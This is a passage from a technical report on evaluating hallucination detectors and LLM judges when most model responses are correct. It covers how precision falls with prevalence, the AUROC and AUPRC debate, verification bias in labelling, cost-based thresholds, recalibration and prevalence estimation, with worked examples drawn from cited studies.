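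## What happens to detectors when most responses are correct

Even with perfect labels, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong as the generator improves, because there are fewer hallucinations to find and more correct responses to flag by mistake. The size of this effect depends on how often current models are wrong.

### How often current models are wrong

Published hallucination rates run from below 1% to above 80%, partly because they measure different things. Some of the highest come from AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reports June 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that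 answered 60% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 86% would have given wrong answers to about 34% of all the questions.

Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the updated benchmark still calculates the rate the same way, at most 2.3% of Gemini 4 Carbon's responses were wrong, and up to half were admissions that it didn't know the answer.

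*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that the factual error rate of GPT-6.1 Terra on OpenAI's internal benchmarks is 16.7%, down from 53.6%. OpenAI's figures for ordinary ChatGPT traffic are lower, at about 5% for gpt-5-thinking and later below 1% in some subject areas for GPT-5.2 Thinking. An error rate of 5% or 1% is therefore realistic for a current model, but many detector tests still use sets in which a third or more of the answers are wrong.

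Low error rates can still produce many errors. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

### From recall to precision

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N responses, πN are hallucinated, and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are correct, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the hallucinated share of all flags, and N cancels out:

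precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, for 1,000 responses.

| Prevalence | Hallucinated responses flagged | Correct responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% |

The same calculation is easier with odds. At a prevalence of 5%, one response is hallucinated for every 19 that are correct. This detector is eight times as likely to flag a hallucinated response as a correct one (0.8 / 0.1), so it produces 8 true flags for every 19 false ones. At 1%, it produces 8 for every 99. For half the flags to be right at 1%, the detector would have to be 99 times as likely to flag a hallucinated response as a correct one. At a recall of 0.8, this would require a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

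Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on a detector from finance. The detector flags each sudden price move in a stock index future as a sign of an official economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates and could tell which detections were false because the announcement dates are public.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Recall | Precision |
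|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 10.5% | 66% | 18% |

Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two sets would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. The formula gives 17.7%, close to the 18.3% that Huang and colleagues measured, though the calculation uses the recall measured on those same dates. The Federal Reserve dates provide no information about false alarms, since every one had a real announcement. Similarly, testing a hallucination detector on answers that are nearly all wrong reveals little about how often it flags correct ones.

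For example, the detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) flagged 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones. This is a weak result, but its precision was 85.2% because the test had three wrong answers for every correct one. Flagging at random would have given 75%. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 9%.

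### What the usual measures hide

The next table shows other measures for the detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

| Measure | 50% hallucinated | 5% hallucinated | 1% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 50.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
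| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |

As hallucinations become rarer, the detector's accuracy rises but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls. At a prevalence of 5%, the detector is less accurate than a rule that flags nothing. A detector is more accurate than that rule only if its precision is above 50%. A less accurate detector can still be useful, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, and a missed hallucination may do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

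F1 ignores the correct responses that a detector passes, so the same detector scores lower when hallucinations are rarer. This makes F1 more informative than accuracy, but hard to compare between datasets. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models as judges of real conversations and reports F1 scores mostly between 0.50 and 0.60, with a best of 0.64. If half the responses were hallucinated, all of these scores would be worse than the 0.67 a detector would get by flagging everything. If only 5% were hallucinated, flagging everything would score about 0.10, and the models' scores would be impressive.

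Kappa also falls, from 0.70 to 0.12, because chance agreement is high when nearly all responses are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues against choosing LLM judges by accuracy or kappa. It recommends balanced accuracy, which doesn't change with prevalence as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

However, balanced accuracy doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. A detector with a recall of 0.71 and a false positive rate of 0.01 also has a balanced accuracy of 85%. In 1,000 responses with a hallucination prevalence of 5%, it would catch about 36 of the 50 hallucinations and raise about 10 false alarms, for a precision of 79%. The detector in the table would catch 40 hallucinations and raise 95 false alarms.

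If the score distributions of correct and hallucinated responses stay the same, AUROC, like balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on the prevalence of hallucinations, but AUPRC does. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC and AUPRC for semantic entropy on answers by Llama 3.2 3B, with wrong answers as the positive class. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

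| Questions | Answers wrong | AUROC | AUPRC | Share of the distance from chance to a perfect AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36% | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 52% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 38% |
| MedicalQA | 78% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 39% |

Random scores would get an AUPRC of 0.78 on MedicalQA, because most answers there are wrong, but only 0.36 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy has its highest AUPRC on MedicalQA, but that doesn't by itself show that it works best there. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences between the figures mean little.

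### Equal AUROCs, different error rates

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a system could use these scores to keep its error rate low by declining to answer some questions. They set a score threshold on one group of questions so that the error rate among accepted answers met a target, then measured the error rate on another group. They repeated this for targets between 5% and 30%.

On TriviaQA answers by Gemma 3 4B, semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict correctness both had an AUROC of 0.752. The system missed its target by an average of 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy and 7.4 with the probe. The 21.5-point average is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15 points, but the comparison illustrates how two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the thresholds a developer would use.

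Semantic entropy can fail here because many answers share the lowest possible score. If 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 30 of those 600 are wrong, for example, no threshold can separate the 30 from the other 570, so the error rate among accepted answers can't go below 5% unless the system rejects everything. Phillips and colleagues found that, on some questions, semantic entropy couldn't meet a 15% error target while accepting a useful number of answers. Combining it with the probe usually helped, because the probe gave different scores to answers with zero entropy. MedicalQA was the main exception.

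### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC for imbalanced data. Part of the case for precision-recall plots comes from Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), who argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots, from which AUROC is calculated, can mislead people about reliability when negatives far outnumber positives. For example, if 1% of responses are hallucinations, a detector that has a recall of 0.8 and passes 90% of correct responses will be wrong in 93% of its flags. Readers who see the 90% figure may conclude that the flags are usually right, but a precision-recall plot shows directly how many are wrong.

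Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to find the first token of each hallucinated passage. In one test, only 2.4% of tokens were such starting points, and their simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of 0.33. It found 39% of the starting points, and 32% of its flags were correct. Its AUPRC was nearly 14 times the chance level, so the probe had learned a good deal, but a reader who saw only the AUROC could easily expect more accurate flags.

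McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for comparing models on imbalanced data. They found it in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. Their argument starts from two formulas:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

Each average is taken over the hallucinated responses, with the threshold set at each one's score in turn. FPR is the false positive rate at that threshold, and the flag rate is the share of all responses that score above it. At high thresholds the detector flags few responses, so dividing by the flag rate gives false positives there more weight. Apart from the constant (1 − π), the two measures differ only in this weighting.

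For example, suppose a detector ranks ten answers from most to least suspect, and the two hallucinated ones come second and sixth. Its AUROC is 0.69, and its AUPRC, the average of the precision at each hallucinated answer, is 0.42. Moving the second-ranked answer to first raises the AUROC to 0.75 and the AUPRC to 0.67. Moving the sixth-ranked answer to fifth instead raises the AUROC to the same 0.75, but the AUPRC only to 0.45.

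McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the metric according to how the detector will be used. They prefer AUROC when that use is not yet known, or when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening. AUPRC suits cases where false positives are harmful and only the highest-scoring items get attention.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation where positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly improved detection in the 5% group, and in a more realistic version it worsened detection in the 1% group. The effect was weaker and less consistent on real datasets, where the groups differed less in prevalence. For a hallucination detector, the groups could be subjects. Tuning by AUPRC might then improve detection on obscure legal questions but neglect easy ones, where errors are rare but users least expect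 them.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly address how people read a plot. McDermott and colleagues accept that a precision-recall curve can be more informative on imbalanced data, but object to treating the area under it as the better measure in every such case. A reviewer who can check 50 responses out of 1,000 cares mostly about the top of the ranking, so AUPRC is the more useful measure there, provided the test set has a realistic prevalence. AUROC gives thresholds that would flag half of all correct responses as much weight as any others, though few developers would use them. Neither area gives the precision at a particular threshold. To calculate that for any prevalence, a developer can apply the formula to the recall and false positive rate at that threshold.

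### Fewer errors, and harder ones to catch

So far, recall has stayed the same as errors became rarer. The recall of a resampling check will probably fall, because the check tends to miss errors that repeat across samples. Better models make fewer errors that vary between samples but about as many that repeat, as Tan and colleagues found for two families of models.

In this invented example, a resampling check flags 90% of errors that vary across samples, 10% of errors that repeat, and 10% of correct answers. The older and newer generators each give 1,000 answers.

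| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Varied errors | 300 | 30 |
| Repeated errors | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 650 | 920 |
| Errors flagged | 275 | 32 |
| Correct answers flagged | 65 | 92 |
| Recall | 79% | 40% |
| Precision | 81% | 26% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 11% | 5.5% |

If recall had stayed at 79%, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced precision to 41%. The change in the mix of errors accounts for the further fall to 26%.

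The check also helps less with the newer generator. Withholding the flagged answers reduces the error rate from 35% to 11% with the older generator, but only from 8% to 5.5% with the newer one, and three quarters of the answers withheld from the newer one are correct.

AUROC also falls, from 0.84 to 0.65 if the check gives only flags, because it depends on the mix of errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), which also divides hallucinations into two kinds, reports that the share of each kind varies substantially between models. A developer who switches to a better generator therefore has to measure recall again, because updating the prevalence in the formula corrects only part of the forecast.

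### Judges that lean towards "correct"

A judge that rarely rejects anything looks more accurate as the generator improves. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges of feedback on student programs recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Suppose one judge recognises 96% of correct responses and 25% of wrong ones, while another recognises 85% of each.

| Responses wrong | Accuracy of the lenient judge | Accuracy of the even-handed judge |
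|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 85% |
| 15% | 85.4% | 85% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 1% | 95.3% | 85% |

When 5% of responses are wrong, the lenient judge is 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the even-handed judge, even though it misses about three quarters of the wrong responses. It catches only 12 or 13 of 50, while the even-handed judge catches 42 or 43. The even-handed judge raises more false alarms (about 143, compared with 38), but its precision is nearly the same (23%, compared with 25%).

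The lenient judge also flags about 50 responses in total, the same as the number that are actually wrong, so the share it flags is almost exactly the hallucination rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains why this is a coincidence. When the generator is often wrong, a judge's misses outnumber its false alarms and make the generator look too accurate, and the reverse happens when the generator is nearly always right. For this judge, misses and false alarms cancel out when about 5% of responses are wrong.

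*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check automated transaction agents, points out that research often measures how well a judge agrees with human preferences, which doesn't show what the judge misses.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

AUROC can also mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions. A detector may score highly by recognising which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones among questions of equal difficulty.

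*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for this:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer in which both come from the same group. In that study, each group is one model's attempts at one problem, but groups could also be subjects or datasets. A score that depends only on the group gives every answer in a group the same value, so its within-group AUROC is exactly 0.5.

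*HalluScan* shows how large the effect could be. The study tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three sets. The hallucination rate was 2.5% on multiple-choice science questions, 74% on real Google searches and 93% on questions about common misconceptions. With 200 answers per set, only 13% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer come from the same set. A detector that based its scores only on which set each question came from would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91. The best detector in the study, which used the model's rating of its own confidence, had 0.69.

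Averaged over the study's separate combinations of model and question set, self-rated confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 and a resampling check with five samples had an AUROC of 0.69. Pooling reversed their ranking, raising self-rated confidence to 0.69 and lowering the resampling check to 0.64. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse rankings in this way and doesn't use pooled AUROC as a main result. But an average over groups can depend heavily on a group with few wrong answers. Much of the resampling check's higher average came from an AUROC of 0.93 on the science questions, where only five of the 200 answers were wrong.

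*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case in software agents. Predictors based on the agent's actions so far had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 for predicting failure, but only 0.50 to 0.54 for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A score based only on each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

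Recognising hard questions is still useful to a reviewer with a single queue of responses, who should probably start with the subjects the model most often gets wrong. But a list of those subjects might be enough to order the queue without a detector. Anyone reporting a pooled AUROC should also report the AUROC within each subject and the AUROC of a score based only on the subject.

### Tests on mostly correct text

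Few studies count a detector's successes and failures on both classes at a realistic prevalence. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does, although its texts were written by people. Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews of machine learning conference submissions against the papers and found that 20 (1.7%) made a claim that the paper contradicted or didn't support. The detectors then had to find those 20 reviews. Precision and accuracy in the table are calculated from the published counts.

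| Judge | Hallucinated reviews flagged (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 99.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 20 | 252 | 7% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 | 3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task | 16 | 264 | 6% | 76.9% |

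A judge that flagged nothing would be 98.3% accurate, and only Claude Opus 4.7 did better. Opus 4.7 flagged just 0.3% of the reviews that weren't hallucinated, so a capable judge can have high precision even when hallucinations are rare. But only 20 reviews were hallucinated, so its true recall could be from about 62% to 97%. The judges also compared a review with a paper, which is easier than checking a fact from memory.

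For the trained version of Qwen3-32B, a balanced test was a poor predictor of precision on real reviews. On a test set in which about half the reviews had artificially inserted errors, the model had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, which imply a false positive rate of about 13%. If only how often errors occurred had changed, its precision on the real reviews would have been about 10%. It was 7% because the false positive rate also rose to 22%, which outweighed the increase in recall to 100%.

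False positive rates can also be lower on real reviews than in the artificial test. GPT-OSS-120B flagged about 82% of the unaltered reviews in the artificial test but only 33% of the real reviews without hallucinations. Its precision still fell from 53% to 5%, but it improved relative to chance. Random flagging would get 50% precision in the artificial test and 1.7% on the real reviews, so GPT-OSS-120B went from barely above chance to three times chance.

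A precision of 7% can be enough for a first screening. The trained Qwen3-32B reduced 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing any of the 20, and Lin, Yao and colleagues suggest passing those 272 to a person or a stronger model.

Precision can be low even when hallucinations are common. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra et al., 2025) tested two existing detectors on conversations between legal experts and a consumer-law chatbot. The conversations averaged about four hallucinations in seven turns. Both detectors had a recall of at least 97% but a precision of only 28% to 31%. They flagged polite offers of help and clarifying questions because nothing in the retrieved legal documents supported them. Correct responses also contain such sentences, so these false alarms would continue however accurate the chatbot became.

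The available tests of resampling checks on mostly correct answers, such as Chauhan and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, report AUROC but not precision. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.7% of the questions correctly.

Precision can be roughly estimated by assuming that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.78 then gives a recall of about 42% at a false positive rate of 10%. Precision would be about 42% with 14.3% of answers wrong, and 8% with 2% wrong. Bhatnagar and colleagues' own detector, a probe on the generator's hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.94. Under the same assumption and at the same false positive rate, its precision would be only 14% with 2% of answers wrong. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate fell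 to 1% would increase precision to about 48%, but recall would fall from 82% to 45%.

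## Setting a threshold and estimating the error rate when hallucinations are rare

To choose a good threshold, a developer needs to know the detector's precision and recall on the responses it will check in use, and measuring these requires labeled responses.

### Collecting labels

The simplest test set is a random sample of real responses. At a prevalence of 5%, a sample of 200 contains about 10 hallucinations on average, though it could easily contain 5 or 15. If the detector catches 8 of 10, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The false positive rate is less uncertain because it is estimated from the other 190 responses. If the detector flags 19 of those, the interval is about 6.5% to 15%. Measuring recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 hallucinations, which means labeling 1,200 randomly sampled responses at a prevalence of 5% and 6,000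 at 1%.

Reviewers read flagged responses anyway, but labels from those responses alone can't show which hallucinations the detector missed. Doctors have the same problem when only patients with a positive screening test go on to have the definitive one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this verification bias and explains that it makes both the test's recall and its false positive rate look too high.

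The remedy is to take separate samples of flagged and unflagged responses, label them, and weight each label by the number of responses it represents. In this invented example, a detector flags 1,350 of 10,000 responses, and a reviewer labels 200 from each group.

| | Responses | Labelled | Found hallucinated | Weight per label | Estimated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 200 | 59 | 6.75 | 398 |
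| Not flagged | 8,650 | 200 | 2 | 43.25 | 87 |

The estimated recall is 398 / (398 + 87), or 82%. The same weights give a false positive rate of 10% and a prevalence just under 5%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 59 / 61, or 97%, and the false positive rate 42%. Medical researchers use the same idea in the Begg and Greenes method, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes as projecting the rates among verified patients onto the unverified ones.

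The recall estimate depends heavily on the two hallucinations found in the unflagged sample. If the reviewer had found one, estimated recall would be 90%, and with three it would be 75%. If the detector really missed 100 hallucinations, there is a 10% chance that the reviewer finds none and concludes that recall is perfect. Even after finding none in 200, the rate among unflagged responses could still be about 1.5%, or 130 missed hallucinations. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of the same mistake in document searches, where a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* similarly concludes from simulations that the standard corrections fail when a test has few false negatives.

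Labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses works well for estimating precision but poorly for estimating recall. In the example, the best split for recall is about six unflagged responses for every flagged one, which is roughly the ratio in a plain random sample. To do clearly better than random sampling, the developer has to divide the unflagged responses further, by score. If the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged responses contained 70 of the 100 missed hallucinations, sampling them more heavily would estimate recall just as accurately with over a third fewer labels.

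Importance sampling gives each response its own probability of selection, which can rise with its score, and weights each label by the inverse of that probability. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluation under extreme class imbalance, notes that researchers consider it more effective than sampling by group. Some of the lowest-scoring responses must still be labeled, because a resampling check gives its lowest scores to errors that recur across samples.

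### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a response has probability p of being hallucinated. Leaving it unflagged costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If an unnecessary check costs $1 and a missed hallucination costs $9, the developer should flag every response with more than a 10% probability of containing a hallucination. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

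The rule requires calibrated probabilities, and most detector scores are not calibrated. In *HalluScan*, most scores from a resampling check fell between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the responses with those scores were hallucinated. The check still had the second-highest pooled AUROC of the six methods, while the method with the best-calibrated scores ranked fourth. A developer can convert scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled responses, for example with logistic regression.

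Costs are implicit in other rules for choosing a threshold. The table compares four rules on 1,000 responses, 50 of them hallucinated. It uses a hypothetical detector whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for hallucinated responses and one for correct ones, with a recall of 80% at a false positive rate of 10%. The last column uses the costs of $1 and $9 from above.

| Rule | Flagged | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost of mistakes |
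|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above a probability of 10% | 113 | 38 | 75 | 34% | $182 |
| Highest Youden's J | 180 | 43 | 137 | 24% | $202 |
| Highest F1 | 49 | 27 | 22 | 56% | $225 |
| Review 30 responses | 30 | 21 | 9 | 69% | $272 |

Youden's J is recall minus the false positive rate. For this detector, it is highest at the score that is equally common among hallucinated and correct responses. A response with that score has a 5% probability of being hallucinated, the same as the prevalence. A threshold of 5% is right only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1%, maximising J is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad. A developer who maximises J is therefore deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, probably without meaning to.

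The threshold with the highest F1 is a probability of about 28%, which is suitable when a miss costs 2.6 times as much as a false alarm. There is no general reason to prefer this threshold either. A fixed review budget needs no threshold. In the last row, the limited budget results in a cost of $272, compared with $182 if there were enough reviewers.

*HALMES* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations in models that interpret images, picks the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false positive rate within a set limit. In the table's example, a limit of 1% would give almost the same result as reviewing 30 responses. This rule suits a product that mainly needs to avoid disturbing users with warnings on correct answers.

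Whichever rule the developer uses, they should choose the threshold with one set of labeled responses and measure its performance on another. With only 10 hallucinations in a sample, luck has a large effect on which threshold looks best.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

A detector calibrated on a balanced test set gives probabilities that are far too high when hallucinations are rare. The correction is simple with odds, which are p / (1 − p):

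new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence) / (odds at the old prevalence)

A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. A prevalence of 50% is odds of 1, and a prevalence of 5% is odds of 1/19. Multiplying 4 by 1/19 gives corrected odds of 4/19, a probability of about 0.17. At a prevalence of 1%, the same response would have a probability of about 0.04.

The correction doesn't change the order of the responses, but it can greatly change how many are flagged at a given threshold. If a developer calibrated the detector from the last table on a balanced set and applied the 10% threshold without correcting, the detector would flag 49% of all correct responses.

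Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. They recalibrated each classifier after weighting every class by its prevalence in use divided by its prevalence in the calibration set. Combined with a decision rule based on error penalties, this lowered the average penalty by 25%, and it still worked when the estimated prevalence was slightly off. Thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to a new prevalence. The most popular recalibration method, which divides all scores by a single number, wasn't enough because it can't shift them up or down. Of 53 publications that used the same image datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

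The correction assumes that scores within each class stay the same and only the proportions change. Godau and colleagues can defend this for many medical images, since a tumour looks the same however common it is. It is harder to defend for hallucinations, because prevalence often falls when the developer switches to a better generator, whose remaining errors may be the ones it repeats across samples, which a detector scores low. If a score has a calibrated probability of 0.80 on a balanced set, it is four times as common among hallucinated responses as among correct ones. If it is only twice as common with the new generator, the right probability at 5% prevalence is 0.10 instead of 0.17. The developer can only detect this change by labelling responses from the new generator.

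A detector can learn the wrong prevalence of hallucinations from its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines nine sets of responses in which people marked the hallucinated words, meaning words that were false or that the evidence didn't support. The table shows the F1 of three detectors at finding those words. Two are trained models, named after their training data, and the third is GPT-5-mini with a prompt.

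| Test set | Words hallucinated | PsiloQA model | RAGTruth model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 3% | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 4% | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 15% | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Mu-SHROOM, questions | 33% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Zhou, summaries | 47% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, and the model trained on it marks something in nearly every response. This barely hurts its score when most responses contain errors, but ruins it when few do. The RAGTruth model was trained on summaries with few hallucinated words and marks too little text in other datasets. The rate of hallucination is only part of the explanation, because the RAGTruth test sets also resemble the model's training text and follow the same annotation rules, which helps it score well on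 them. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, varied much less.

Huang and Lane point out that balancing the training classes doesn't solve this, because a balanced set doesn't resemble real use either. They recommend including enough rare errors to learn from while preserving the expected proportions or modelling them explicitly. For a detector that scores whole responses, uncorrected scores could be very misleading. If it was calibrated on data in which 96% of responses were hallucinated, a score of 0.96 only matches the base rate, so it provides no evidence either way. The odds formula converts that score to 0.05 when the prevalence is 5%.

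### Adding a second check

When no threshold gives acceptable precision, a developer can use a sensitive detector to screen all the responses and have a more precise judge, or a person, check the ones it flags. Unlike a setup that sends only uncertain cases to a second model, this one rechecks every flagged response.

Suppose a screening detector has 95% recall and a 25% false positive rate, and a confirming judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the average results on 1,000 responses, 50 of which are hallucinations.

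| | Responses the judge reads | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 47.5 | 237.5 | 17% |
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 285 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 78% |
| Both, with shared false alarms | 285 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 47% |

If the detector's and the judge's mistakes are unrelated, the judge wrongly confirms only 5% of the detector's 237.5 false alarms, and precision rises to 78%. In the last row, the detector flags every correct response that the judge would flag. Precision is then no better than the judge's own, and the detector's only benefit is saving money by sending the judge fewer responses. Real detector-judge pairs will fall between these two cases. In every case, the judge doesn't see the hallucinations that the detector misses.

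*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this design to test an assistant that answers clinical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and runs entirely on an Android device. Three language models, each with three prompts, answered 2,989 questions, each supplied with the relevant guideline passages. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the passages or added a clinical claim that they didn't support, so the study measures faithfulness.

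Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, screened every answer. Its precision was 0.36 to 0.57, because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. GPT-5 then reviewed each flagged answer and sorted it by cause. For the model and prompt that Ren chose for the assistant, GPT-5 confirmed 99 flags, or 3.3% of all answers, and dismissed 33 as omissions or refusals. Those counts imply a precision of about 0.75 for Lynx in this configuration, so the reported range is only a rough guide. Both figures assume that GPT-5 judged the flagged answers correctly.

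The choice of confirming model mattered. Ren had tried gpt-oss-120b as a hallucination judge, but like Lynx, it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations, so it would have confirmed many of Lynx's false alarms.

Ren also tried to estimate how many hallucinations Lynx had missed. GPT-5 judged 50 unflagged answers in each configuration, and Ren extrapolated from these to the remaining 2,800 or so, with each judged answer representing about 56. The results were implausible. Qwen3.5-397B, with the most detailed prompt, had the lowest rate of confirmed hallucinations in the study (0.97%) but the highest extrapolated rate (96%), meaning GPT-5 faulted about 48 of the 50 answers. Ren attributes this to a criterion that counted any detail missing from three short passages as unsupported, which penalises long answers even when they are medically sound.

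The sample of 50 was small, but the main problem was the labelling criterion, and the weights magnified its effect. Ren instead reports the confirmed rate, which is better for comparing models but leaves out the unfaithful answers that Lynx missed, so the true rate could be well above 3.3%.

### Estimating the overall rate

A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.10 flags 13.5% of responses when only 5% are hallucinated. A developer can recover the true rate because the flagged share has a known structure:

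flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.8 − 0.10), or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation for LLM judges. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening.

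When hallucinations are rare, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is 12% instead of 10%, the same 13.5% flag rate implies a prevalence of 2.2%. At 14%, the estimate is negative. Based on the random sample of 200, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 6.5% to 15%, which gives prevalence estimates from 9.5% to below zero.

An interval for the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty in recall and in the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or not. In an earlier test on 164 pairs, its recall was 87% and its false positive rate was 3.2%. The study repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for both rates, and took the middle 95% of the results. The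 study acknowledges that this interval doesn't account for any difference in error rates between the 164 pairs and the rest.

Correcting the detector's flagged share can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the detector. If 10 of 200 randomly sampled responses are labelled as hallucinations, the estimated rate is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. We could instead use those labels to measure the detector's error rates, then correct its flagged share on a very large unlabelled set. The estimate is still 5%, but its standard error is 3.1 points under the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. The same formula implies that the best calibration set for this detector has about 14 correct responses for every hallucinated one.

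Correction makes more sense when the labels already exist, for example when tracking a generator's hallucination rate from week to week. The corrected estimate remains valid if the prevalence changes, as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

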